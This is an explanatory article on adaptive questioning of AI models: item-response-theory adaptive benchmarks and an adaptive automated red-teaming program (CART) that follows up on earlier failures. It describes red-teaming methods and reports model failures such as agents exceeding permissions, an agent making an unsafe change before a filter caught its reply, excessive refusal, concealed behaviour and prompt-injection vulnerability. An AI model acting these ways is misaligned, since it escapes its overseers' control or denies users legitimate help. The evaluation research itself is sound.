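# Adaptive follow-up questioning of AI systems and their developers

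## What adaptive questioning is and when it can help

In adaptive questioning, each question depends on earlier answers, as when a doctor takes a medical history or a barrister cross-examines a witness. In fixed questioning, such as a written exam or a census form, the questioner sets every question in advance. People who evaluate artificial intelligence use both methods. They question AI models to measure their capabilities, find their failures, bring out concealed behaviour and check particular answers. They also question AI companies about the safety of what they build. The questioner may be a person, a program or an official body. The subject, meaning whoever answers, may be a model, a company or a person.

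The models are mostly language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, having learned from a vast body of writing which continuations are likely. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. In a multi-turn conversation, the user and the model take turns, and the model bases each reply on the whole exchange so far, so earlier questions can affect later answers. A questioner can also start a fresh conversation, in which the model, unlike a human witness, has no memory of the previous one (unless it has a separate memory feature). Performance over several turns needs to be measured separately. *TurnWise* (2026), a benchmark for conversation, compares a model's replies in multi-turn conversations with the same model's replies to equivalent single prompts. A win rate below 50% for the multi-turn replies means that the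 conversation has made them worse.

The answers also have to be graded, and when there are thousands of them, evaluators often use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's responses, usually against written criteria. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, describes automatic grading as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems. Judges are cheaper and faster than people, but they have known biases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists a sensitivity to the order of the responses and a preference for the judge's own writing. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judge models with human labels. On one widely used set of comparisons, a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time scored only about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is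 perfect agreement. The 85% leaves out comparisons that people called ties, which probably explains part of the gap. A judge's mistake distorts the score in a fixed test, and in adaptive questioning it can also lead to a poorly chosen next question.

### The questioning loop

The questioner starts with a hypothesis about the subject, which may be a guess, and asks a question. They use the answer to revise the hypothesis and choose the next question. The next question is useful if the remaining hypotheses predict different answers to it. The questioner stops when the budget runs out, the estimate is precise enough, or no likely answer would change the conclusion.

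Sheppert (2026), in *DepthCharge*, built a loop of this kind to test how deep a language model's knowledge of a topic goes. The program starts with several branches of the topic, such as the causes and the symptoms of influenza. For each branch it searches for a checkable fact, writes a question from it, asks the model and scores the reply against the fact. After a correct reply, it asks a more specific question about concepts the model mentioned. A reply that mentions influenza viruses might lead to a question about the mutations that let the virus resist the drug oseltamivir. The program asks 30 questions at each depth, divided among the surviving branches, and by default stops when the survival rate drops below 20%. Across five models and four topics, depth scores ranged from 3.45 to 7.55, and no model led on every topic. When the program finds no checkable fact for a branch, it marks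 that probe as failed, so a low score may reflect a lack of public sources as well as gaps in the model's knowledge.

The stopping rule needs as much care as the questions. Suppose a judge model misreads 1% of harmless replies as failures, independently each time. After 200 replies from a harmless subject, the chance of at least one false alarm (a finding of error, deception or misbehaviour where there is none) is about 87%. A questioner who continues until they find something will therefore nearly always have something to report. This is a reason to set a limit on the number of questions beforehand and to repeat any finding before believing it.

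### What would count as success

The loop serves quite different jobs, and a good result in one can be meaningless in another.

Estimating a level means placing the subject on a scale, such as ability in mathematics. A good estimate has a small error for the number of questions asked. Each test question is called an item, and the test draws its items from an item bank. *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the simple example of a system that fails an item of difficulty 0.8 and passes one of 0.6. Its ability probably lies between the two, so items outside that range would waste time. Asking fewer questions can matter because running one model through all of HELM, a large fixed benchmark, can take over 4,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

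In the search for unknown faults, the questioner does not know what the fault is or whether there is one. The main example is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave unsafely. Success here is the number of distinct, genuine and serious failures found within a budget. Testers often report the discovered failure rate, which is the share of their own probes that produced a failure. This rate differs from how often failures occur in use, and a better searcher will raise it even if the system has not become worse. It can also mislead about the variety of faults, because fifty rewordings of one successful probe may produce a high rate while revealing only one fault.

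A hidden behaviour is harder to uncover because the subject's answers may mislead the questioner. Researchers use the term for a tendency that a model has but does not admit to when asked directly. Measuring success requires both subjects that have the behaviour and subjects that lack it. A questioner who accuses every subject of concealment will catch all those that have the behaviour, and the method's failure will be visible only in the false alarms among the rest.

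The remaining job is to test one claim, usually an answer that the subject has already given. A challenge can dislodge a right answer as well as repair a wrong one, so a fair test reports both rates. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, put multiple-choice questions to small open models and then objected, without giving a reason, that the answer seemed wrong. Let *a* be the share of first answers that were right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model then corrected, and *k* the share of right answers that it abandoned. Accuracy changes by

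(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

When allowed long replies, the model Qwen3-4B initially answered 66.0% of questions correctly. After being challenged, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, for a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. At the same two rates, the challenge would have lowered its accuracy if it had started above about 76%. When Lee cut the replies short, the correction rate fell to 12.3% and the gain disappeared. A count of abandoned answers alone would not have shown the corrections or the net gain.

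### When adapting saves questions

How much adapting helps depends on which questions the questioner may ask. Suppose a subject could be at any of 64 levels and every answer is truthful. The table gives the number of yes-or-no questions needed to guarantee finding the level.

| Permitted question | Adaptive | Fixed |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Is it at least *k*?" | 6 | 63 |
| "Is it in this group?", for any group of levels | 6 | 6 |
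| "Is it exactly *k*?" | 63 | 63 |

By asking "is it at least *k*?", the adaptive questioner can halve the range each time. If the true level is 23, the questioner asks whether it is at least 33 (no), 17 (yes), 25 (no), 21 (yes), 23 (yes) and 24 (no). No method can guarantee finding the level in fewer than six questions, because five yes-or-no answers form only 32 patterns and there are 64 levels to tell apart. A fixed list has to include every threshold from 2 to 64. If it omits "is it at least 24?", for example, levels 23 and 24 give the same answers to every question on the list.

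The advantage disappears if the questioner may ask about any grouping of the possibilities. As Lecomte, Ódor and Thiran (2020) explain in *The power of adaptivity in source identification with time queries*, the questioner can then number the possibilities in binary and ask for each digit. Counting from zero, level 23 is number 22, or 010110 in binary, and six questions fixed in advance recover those digits. The answers, no-yes-no-yes-yes-no, are the same six that the halving procedure obtained. To get the second digit, the questioner asks whether the level is in either 17–32 or 49–64. Someone restricted to thresholds cannot ask that, and has to learn which half contains the level before choosing the next threshold.

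Adapting helps when the available questions are restricted and earlier answers show which of them matters next. Restriction alone is not enough. Asking "is it exactly *k*?" is more restrictive still, but adapting then saves nothing in the worst case, because a "no" removes one level and gives no hint about where to look among the others. The figure of 63 follows from a formula by Katona that *Generalising separating families of fixed size* (2015) sets out.

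A gap of 6 against 63 is also the largest possible with six yes-or-no questions. An adaptive plan of six steps has one possible first question, two possible second ones, then four, eight, sixteen and thirty-two, and a fixed list could include all 63. *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (2017) gives the same bound, 2^*q* − 1 fixed questions for *q* adaptive ones, for testing properties of functions with yes-or-no outputs. The argument assumes that an answer does not depend on what came before it, which is reasonable across fresh conversations with a model but doubtful within one. It also assumes that somebody could write out all the branches. That is hopeless with free-text replies, where the next question may take up a word that nobody expected, and this is probably the strongest practical reason to adapt.

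Wrong answers weaken the case for adaptive questioning. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, halving ends at the right level only when all six answers are right, which happens 53% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises that to about 84%, but takes 18 questions. Errors also affect fixed lists. The fixed method in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) compares the target with every level equally often, so the number of questions still grows in proportion to the number of levels.

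But repetition helps only if the errors are independent, and a language model's errors often aren't. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) took 81 wrong answers that the open model Qwen2.5-7B had kept after the question was repeated once. Asking again through the fifth turn corrected two of them, and asking in a fresh conversation corrected none. Lee's models corrected many errors after a bare challenge, but they had answer options and space to reason, whereas Tran asked for brief factual answers. More generally, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that gains as large as those from halving typically appear only when the patterns are fairly simple and the noise is favourable.

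Adaptive questioning is also of limited help in finding a fault for the first time. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke (2011) considers a program that must learn where a single interval lies on a line by asking whether chosen points fall inside it. If the interval represents a fault, every answer is the same until a question lands in it, so none of those answers guides the next question. If the fault covers one input in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 random probes to have a 95% chance of hitting it. After the first hit, repeatedly halving the search range finds both edges quickly. Adaptive red-teaming can help before the first hit only where near misses are recognisable, for instance when a model hesitates before it refuses.

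If there is no fault, a run of clean answers cannot establish that. Hanneke cites a proof that, in this case, finding a good answer and verifying it takes essentially as many examples as learning without choosing the questions. A questioner may therefore find a fault with few questions but still need many to show that none is left.

### What adapting costs

Subjects that receive different questions are harder to compare. Item response theory statistically models how the chance of a right answer depends on the subject's ability and the question's properties. It can put subjects on a common scale when the questions come from a bank with known properties, but the properties of questions written on the spot are not known in advance. In Sheppert's procedure, a model's own wording shapes the questions it gets, and its scores depend on which model checks the answers. Similarly, if a reviewer presses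 one company harder than another, a longer list of admissions may reflect the harder questioning. Asking every subject the same opening questions before adapting preserves some basis for comparison.

A follow-up can also lead the subject toward a particular answer. When Tran told the model the correct answer, it corrected 75% to 95% of the same 81 errors, depending on the phrasing. The model also changed many right answers to wrong ones after being told a plausible wrong answer. So if a questioner names the suspected answer and the model repeats it, this is weak evidence that the suspicion was correct.

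Each follow-up question also reveals something about what the questioner suspects. Neequaye, Lorson and Barnett (2026), in *How Interviewees Determine What Interviewers Want to Know*, had people play informants on a drug gang and write down what they thought their interviewer wanted to know. In two experiments, with 318 and 292 participants, more specific questions led them to focus on more specific details, whether they were playing a cooperative or a resistant informant. Participants did not have to decide what to disclose, so the experiments do not show evasion. *How intelligence interviewees mentally identify relevant information* assumes that unwilling interviewees, who sometimes claim to have forgotten, work out the interviewer's aims to avoid serving them. A company that hears a pointed question about one test learns that the reviewer has doubts about it, and over repeated rounds a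 subject may learn how the questioner chooses what to ask.

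## Measuring a model's ability with questions chosen as the test goes on

In a computerized adaptive test, a computer picks each question to suit the ability that the answers so far suggest, and it stops when the score is precise enough. Exam boards use such tests to license nurses and doctors. The procedure resembles repeatedly halving the range of possible abilities, but each answer only shifts the estimate instead of ruling out half the range, because a strong subject sometimes misses an easy question and a weak one sometimes guesses the answer to a hard one.

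### How the test works

The questioner first calibrates the item bank. This means collecting many earlier subjects' answers and using them to estimate the properties of each item. The usual choice in item response theory is the two-parameter model, in which the probability *P* that a subject answers an item correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where exp is the exponential function. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the subject's ability and *b* for the item's difficulty. Both lie on the same scale, and when they are equal the subject has a 50% chance. The discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply the chance rises with ability. A subject one unit above an item's difficulty has an 82% chance if *a* is 1.5, but only 62% if *a* is 0.5. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so testers usually give the calibration group a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

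A simpler model gives every item the same discrimination, and a larger one adds a minimum chance of guessing the right answer. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares all three on mathematics problems in 11 languages and on parts of the knowledge test MMLU in English, German and Spanish. Letting discrimination vary improved the fit in every case, while allowing for guessing changed it little.

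Once the bank is ready, the test runs as a loop:

1. Ask an item of medium difficulty.
2. Estimate θ from all the answers so far. Most programs combine the answers with a prior assumption about where abilities lie, because an unbroken run of correct answers would otherwise imply infinite ability.
3. Calculate how informative each unused item would be at that estimate, and ask the most informative one.
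4. Repeat until the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in θ, falls to a target set beforehand.

The measure in step 3 is Fisher information, which in the two-parameter model equals *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). It is greatest when *P* is one half, so the best item is one the subject has an even chance of passing. Information adds up across items, provided that among subjects of equal ability, passing one item doesn't make passing another more or less likely. The standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

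If every item in a bank has *a* = 1.5 and the target standard error is 0.3, the test needs a total information of 1/0.3², or about 11.1. An item matched to the subject's ability provides 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.5625, so 20 items are enough. If the items are one unit too easy, the test needs 34. If they are two units too easy, the subject gets 95% of them right, each provides about 0.102, and the test needs about 110. A real test takes somewhat more than 20 items even with a good bank, because the first few are chosen using a poor estimate of the subject's ability. Halving the standard error to 0.15 takes four times as many items.

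Sharper items make adapting more valuable. An item with *a* = 3 gives 2.25 units of information when its difficulty matches the subject's ability, four times as much as before, but only about 0.02 when the two are two units apart. Such an item is useful only once the questioner roughly knows the subject's ability.

### Tests on language models

Reports of these tests often emphasize that they use at least 90% fewer questions than the full benchmark. Part of that reduction comes from stopping early, and part may come from scoring by estimated ability or avoiding poor questions. A fixed subset of the benchmark can have all of these advantages. Isolating the gain from adapting therefore requires comparing the adaptive test with a well-chosen fixed subset of the same length, scored in the same way.

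In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on a confidential Chinese bank of 2,815 multiple-choice medical questions. The questions' statistical properties came from the answers of more than 40,000 fourth- and fifth-year medical students. Each model answered the full bank and then took a separate adaptive test, which stopped when the standard error reached 0.3. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average, and its estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. The average time per model fell from nearly seven hours to about eight minutes.

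Most of that saving comes from stopping the test early rather than from adapting it. In a simulation with 3,600 artificial test-takers, Zheng and colleagues stopped the test once the standard error fell to 0.316. This took 89 items on average in random order and 58 when the items were chosen adaptively. Stopping early therefore removed 2,726 of the 2,815 items, and adapting removed another 31. Among the real models, the typical error was 0.150 for the adaptive test and 0.174 for random subsets of the same length, although averaging over 100 runs had smoothed the random figure. The study compared the adaptive test only with the full bank and random subsets, so it cannot show whether a well-chosen fixed subset would have done as well.

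The study also reports that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. This is surprisingly good, because more than a dozen neighbouring pairs differed by 0.02 or less on the full bank, and errors of around 0.15 should have swapped several of them. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used a much larger set of models. Their system, ATLAS, estimates item properties from public leaderboard results. For HellaSwag, a common-sense test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, they calibrated 5,600 items on 3,467 models and tested the system on 386 others. ATLAS starts with the item closest to ability 0, then picks at random from the five most informative items so that it doesn't give every model the same few. It gives at least 30 items and stops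 when the standard error reaches a chosen target, or after 500 items. With a target of 0.1, it used an average of 41 HellaSwag items, and its ability estimates had a mean absolute error of 0.157 units compared with estimates from the full item bank.

ATLAS was also compared with fixed subsets of questions, some carefully chosen and some random. One of the chosen subsets came from *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), which had shown that 100 curated questions could stand in for the roughly 14,000 in MMLU. On HellaSwag, the 97 items from *tinyBenchmarks* gave an error of 0.198, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, ATLAS used 70 items and had an error of 0.150, the same as 100 random items, while a 249-item subset from another project, MetaBench, had an error of 0.096. The comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of adapting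 the questions, because the tests differ in length and the other projects had selected their subsets to predict percentage scores.

Converting the ability estimates back to percentages also removes most of ATLAS's lead in accuracy. After conversion, its average error on HellaSwag was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the *tinyBenchmarks* subset, and on GSM8K it was 3.9, compared with 2.6 for 100 random items. ATLAS's test is still shorter, but that may not justify the calibration for someone who only wants to know how a model would have scored on the full benchmark.

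Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) separate the effects of scoring and question selection more clearly in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They tested six models at 61 to 94 points during training, on six benchmarks, with item properties calibrated on 102 other models. They checked validity by measuring how well a model's score on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark for the same skill. With 100 random items scored by percentage correct, the prediction was off by 16.9 places on average. Scoring random items by estimated ability reduced this to 10.6, and adaptive selection reduced it further to 8.7, so most of the improvement came from the scoring. With 500 items, adaptive selection made little difference (8.4 against 8.3).

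Adaptive selection had a much larger effect on noise. Hofmann and colleagues measured how much the score fluctuated between successive points in training, relative to its overall change. With 100 random items, the figure was 19.8 with percentage scoring and 17.8 with ability scoring. Adaptive selection cut it to 6.1. An adaptive test of the same length as MetaBench's fixed subsets, which averaged 143 items, had almost the same validity (8.6 against 8.7) but was far less noisy (5.5 against 17.9). MetaBench has its own scoring method, so some of that gap may not be due to adaptive selection. Still, a developer tracking a training run has more to gain from an adaptive test than someone who wants a single ranking.

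These figures also answer a 2024 criticism by Madaan and colleagues, who wrote of a "false promise of item response theory" because short tests built with it gave noisier results. Hofmann and colleagues found the same problem in the *tinyBenchmarks* subset, which scored 30.5 for noise, worse than random items. They reply that earlier methods used the theory to build fixed subsets and left out the adaptive part.

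The closest thing to a fair comparison comes from safety testing. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) treated a safe response as a correct answer and compared three ways of choosing items, all scored by estimated ability. They built the fixed subset by repeatedly adding the item that most reduced the standard errors of the calibration models. In each trial, they held back ten models for the test. The table gives the rank correlation with the full benchmark, where 1 means an identical order. The number of items is the smallest at which the adaptive test reached 0.90, except on SafetyBench, where it never reached that level.

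| Benchmark (total items) | Items used | Adaptive | Chosen fixed subset | Random subset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (5,694) | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team (1,000) | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| WMDP, biology (1,273) | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| SimpleSafety (100) | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench (400) | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| SafetyBench (11,435) | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

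The adaptive test never beat the chosen fixed subset by more than 0.05, and the test lengths were chosen based on the adaptive test's performance, which slightly favours it. With 38 items on AIR-Bench, the fixed subset was ahead, 0.95 to 0.94. On SafetyBench, both did much worse than randomly selected items. Another fixed subset, spread evenly across difficulty levels, reached 0.91 on SafetyBench, so the first two methods had probably selected too narrow a set of items.

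Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive selection when accuracy per item matters most, and a fixed subset when comparability and simplicity matter more. They think calibration may not be worth the effort for a single evaluation or a small benchmark. That seems right, and the small margins in the table support a fixed subset more strongly than their summary suggests. The scores describe a model's general tendency to respond safely, so finding its worst failures is a separate task.

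### The assumption of a single ability

Scores from different sets of questions are comparable only if a single number for each model can predict how well it does across the whole question bank. If a model does better on hard questions than its results on easy ones would suggest, its score depends on which questions it was given.

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this across generations of models in *CurveShift*. Newer models seem to have made their largest gains on harder tasks. In data from the evaluation organisation METR, a statistical model with a single rising ability reproduced most of this pattern, so it might not mean that the models' profile of strengths has changed. Older systems already pass most easy tasks, so further gains have to come on hard ones.

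A smaller effect remained in competitive programming, the only kind of task covered by Meng and colleagues' result. They compared 66 models on 1,055 problems, estimating each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone and then checking its results on the hard ones. Models released from September 2024 onwards did better on the hard problems than predicted, by about 0.40 on the log-odds scale, which is enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%. With *a* = 1.5, that is equivalent to 0.27 units of ability, nearly as large as the standard error of 0.3 at which a test might stop. An adaptive test that gave such a model mostly hard problems would therefore rate it higher than a test of easy and medium problems would. Asking more questions would reduce the standard error but not this difference.

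A single scale is less promising for safety. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that a model may refuse direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of it. A single safety score could conceal that weakness, and an adaptive test might include too few relevant items to reveal it. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate scale to each benchmark after finding that one scale for all six worked worse. They also tried estimating several abilities for each model, but this did not help either.

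The evidence that the medical bank measures a single ability comes from the students' answers, in which the strongest common factor was more than seven times as large as the next. Language models' answers may not share that pattern, so Zheng and colleagues treat a model's θ as an index of performance on this bank, not as a human-like trait. They found a correlation of about 0.83 between the adaptive scores of 34 models and their results on open-ended medical questions, which suggests that the index reflects more than skill at multiple choice.

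### Errors in the item bank

An adaptive test depends heavily on the estimated item properties, and its selection rule can magnify errors in them. Because information rises with the square of *a*, the program tends to select items with high estimated discrimination, including those whose estimates are too high by chance. If the true value is 1.5 and the estimate is 1.8, the program overestimates the information from a matched item by 44%. The test may then stop too early and report too small a standard error.

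Something like this may have happened in ATLAS. On HellaSwag, Li and colleagues observed a mean absolute error of 0.157, about twice the 0.08 expected if the errors had followed a bell curve with the target standard error of 0.1. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the observed error was 0.064, in line with the target. Other explanations are possible, since ATLAS uses different estimation methods for the short test and the full bank. But anyone using such a stopping rule should compare its estimates with those from the full bank on at least a few models.

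Calibrating on more models reduces these chance errors. ATLAS used thousands, whereas Spagliardi and colleagues had only 19 for SafetyBench after holding back ten. Small changes to the calibration set may have little effect on difficulty estimates. *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, describes adding five models to an original 35 and recalibrating 2,000 items. The order of difficulty hardly changed, with a rank correlation that rounded to 1.00. This result doesn't show whether discrimination estimates are as stable, or what would happen if most of the new models were much stronger than the old ones.

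Adaptive tests also reduce the problem of faulty items. When the answer key is wrong, able subjects lose marks for right answers, so the item separates strong from weak subjects poorly. It therefore gets a low estimate of *a*, and the program is unlikely to pick it. Hofmann and colleagues checked this on MMLU, using labels from an earlier project that looked for errors in the questions. A random set of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. A fixed subset chosen for high discrimination should give much of the same protection.

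The protection is weakest at the top of the scale. If no model in the calibration set gave the keyed answer, the item may be extremely difficult or the key may be wrong. It is impossible to tell which from the response data, so someone has to check the item itself. Such checks are probably overdue for many benchmarks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found significant and varied weaknesses in how well they measure.

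### Models stronger than the calibration set

Predicting a model's score from a few items is least reliable when the model is better than older ones, and people usually want to test a new model because it may be better. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, examined 11 ways of estimating a full benchmark score from 50 items, using 19 benchmarks with results for at least 84 models each. They first split the models at random into calibration and test groups. In a second experiment, they calibrated on the weakest half and tested on the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

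| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Item response theory with a chosen subset | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Prediction corrected by the sample | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression learns how results on the 50 items relate to the total score, and that relation did not hold for stronger models. The method in the last row predicts the new model's result on every item from older models' results, then uses the 50 observed answers to correct the average error in those predictions. It was the only method that beat a random sample on average in both conditions, but its advantage was modest, and 100 random items did better still with stronger models, at 3.1 points.

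None of the 11 methods is adaptive, so the study does not directly test ATLAS or Fluid Benchmarking. The results for item response theory are still encouraging for both. Item response theory lost its advantage over random sampling when the models got stronger, but it did not fail as regression did.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, partly dispute Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of items matters little. They chose questions that were closely related to the total score but overlapped little with one another, and combined them with a more flexible form of regression. On benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, this beat the earlier methods they tested, unless they had results from very few models to learn from. They recommend their subsets for jobs such as following a training run, but advise against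 using them on models much stronger or weaker than those that supplied the data, since such a model may pass or fail every question. For stronger models they agree that the corrected prediction works best, so the disagreement is mostly about testing models similar to those that supplied the data.

An adaptive test copes better in one respect, because it can move a strong model on to hard items, but it cannot go beyond the hardest item in the bank. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that all the items every calibration model got wrong receive the same maximum difficulty, so a stronger new model soon reaches a group of items that the program cannot rank. They recommend recalibrating regularly with results from new models. Neither their experiments nor those on ATLAS deliberately tested models stronger than all those in the calibration set. Li and colleagues instead split their models into two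 groups of similar ability.

The hardest item in the medical bank has a difficulty of 1.44, but the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, had an ability of 2.25 on the full bank. The adaptive test needed 73 items for o1 but only 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose ability of 0.25 was well within the bank's range of difficulty. It also rated each of the seven strongest models 0.12 to 0.26 units higher than the full bank did. The average bias across all 38 models was only −0.03, because the test rated many of the middling models too low.

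The test stops working when the subject's ability is further above the bank. If a subject is four units above every item and *a* is 1.5, each answer gives only about 0.0055 of information, and reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take around 2,000 items. A program with a maximum length will stop well before that and report an estimate that depends heavily on its prior assumption. The questioner then needs harder items, calibrated together with some of the old ones so that both sets share a scale. Until those exist, it is safer to report only that the model's ability lies above the range of the bank.

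## Searching for unsafe responses by following up on earlier failures

Many automated red-teaming programs send a fixed set of prompts and grade the replies. Adaptive programs follow up on the failures they find. They usually report more failures, but other differences between the two methods can also raise the count.

### How CART chooses its tests

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive program from Microsoft Research with three roles, each filled by a language model. The Challenger writes a test, the Target takes it, and the Judge decides whether the Target failed. The Target may also be an agent, a model that can use tools such as email and files. CART gives agents mock tools, which record what the agent tries to do without affecting anything real.

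The program sorts its tests into 12 risk categories. Some concern harmful requests, while others cover invented facts, refusals of legitimate requests, and agents that exceed their permissions. Each round has seven steps:

1. The program reads the record of earlier tests, failures and scores in each category.
2. It chooses a category and a general strategy for testing it.
3. If a suitable case exists in its bank of stored tests, it may retrieve one as a starting point.
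4. The Challenger writes a new test, using the stored case and the earlier results.
5. The Target replies, or carries out a task with the mock tools.
6. The Judge decides whether the Target failed and rates the failure's severity, its reach, how repeatable it seems, and its own confidence.
7. The program combines these ratings into a risk score out of 5, with 0 for a pass, and saves the record for the next round.

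In step 2, CART chooses most categories by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for dividing effort between options with unknown rewards. If a category has produced *f* failures in *n* tests, CART models its failure rate with the distribution Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1), which starts flat and narrows as tests accumulate. CART then draws one random value from each category's distribution and tests the category with the highest draw.

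For example, suppose category A has failed 3 tests out of 10. A category that has passed its only test still draws a higher value than A 46% of the time, because one test is little evidence. After ten passes, that falls to about 5%. The program therefore returns mostly to known weaknesses but sometimes tries categories it has barely tested. It may drop a category too soon, since one with a true failure rate of 2% would pass its first ten tests 82% of the time.

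CART is also designed to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly. The Challenger receives short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five with the highest risk scores, and must make the new test differ in at least three respects, such as subject, language or format.

In one 99-round run, the first 12 rounds covered every category once and produced no failures. The first failure came in round 13, in a category about repeating and building on false information. Of the remaining 87 rounds, 58 went to the two weakest categories.

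### CART compared with fixed prompts

Zhang and colleagues compared CART with replay, in which the program sends each stored case to the Target unchanged. They tested seven models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the Challenger and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the Judge. In all three families of tests, CART produced a higher failure rate and average risk score than replay for every Target that had a replay result.

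The Frontier family has 76 cases, mostly from catalogues of security incidents and risks. The gap between CART and replay in this family was widest for models that almost never failed the original cases. The JAH family has 760 prompts from three public benchmarks of harmful requests. CART raised GLM-5.2's failure rate on this family by 15.07 percentage points, but made less difference for Grok 4.3, which already failed more of the original prompts. The gap was largest in the Agentic family, which has 3,254 cases for agents with tools. Replay found almost no failures there, while CART found a substantial number for every model.

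Grading an agent's actions as well as its words probably helps find such failures. In one agentic test, a safety filter blocked the agent's final reply, but the record of its actions showed it had already made an unsafe change.

These gaps could reflect other differences between the methods as well as the value of adapting. In CART, a capable model, the Challenger, writes the tests, and its rewriting might cause more failures even without seeing any results. The study never has the Challenger rewrite prompts without feedback, so it cannot separate the effect of rewriting from that of adapting. The methods also count different failures. The original JAH prompts mainly test whether a model goes along with harmful requests. CART's failure rates on JAH were high for invented facts, false claims about the model's own identity and excessive refusal, but among the lowest for bypassing the model's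 safeguards.

The JAH results are less one-sided when broken down by capability. Replay and CART both covered three capabilities for all seven models, and Replay had the higher average risk score in eight of these 21 comparisons. In four of those eight, all on proper tool use, CART's score was exactly zero, so the fixed prompts found failures that the adaptive search missed. The study does not give the number of tests behind each score, and some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, they are a good reason to run the fixed prompts as well.

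### What changing the Judge did

Zhang and colleagues also ran CART on the Frontier cases 49 times, once for each pairing of the seven models as Challenger and Judge. Kimi K2.6 was always the Target. The table lists the failure rates for replay and for two of the Challengers.

| Judge | Replay | Claude as Challenger | GPT-5.5 as Challenger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.1% | 20.3% | 27.7% |
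| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 17.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 9.7% | 77.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.5% | 26.4% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% | 24.3% | 51.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.0% | 19.0% | 67.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.8% | 27.0% | 66.0% |

All 49 runs had a higher failure rate than replay with the same Judge, so the increase does not depend on one lenient or severe Judge. The size of the increase does vary with the Judge, however. With GPT-5.5 as Challenger and the same Target model, changing the Judge moved the failure rate from 27.7% to 77.0%.

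Averaged over all the pairings, the Judge's effect seems much smaller. Zhang and colleagues attribute 73.9% of the variation to the Challenger, 5.6% to the Judge and 20.5% to the particular pairing. But the Judge's scores also influence which tests come next, so two Judges that score a few early replies differently can lead to different later tests. The study ran each pairing only once, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

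Six other models separately checked the scoring by reviewing 282 verdicts from a run in which Kimi had filled all three roles. They agreed with the pass-or-fail verdict in 98.9% of reviews. However, the review prompt included the original verdict, which may have influenced the reviewers, and no person checked the results. A more useful test would give all seven Judges the same transcripts from the GPT-5.5 runs, where their failure rates differed most.

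Longer runs don't resolve the differences between runs either. In the seven GPT-5.5 runs, the average failure rate barely changed between 225 and 285 tests, from 57.73% to 57.83%. Each run's failure rate had stabilized, but the rates differed widely from run to run.

### How much of the gain comes from adapting

Some of the extra failures in an adaptive search come from trying more often. If a prompt causes a failure 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 392 attempts is 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this example to criticise a published comparison that gave one method 392 attempts per prompt and the other only one. They also ran 160 unmodified prompts 50 times each on an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and 83% of the prompts produced at least one reply that counted as a failure. An earlier study had reported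 88% for the best of 17 elaborate methods, with about the same number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, but the elaborate method may have added little beyond repetition.

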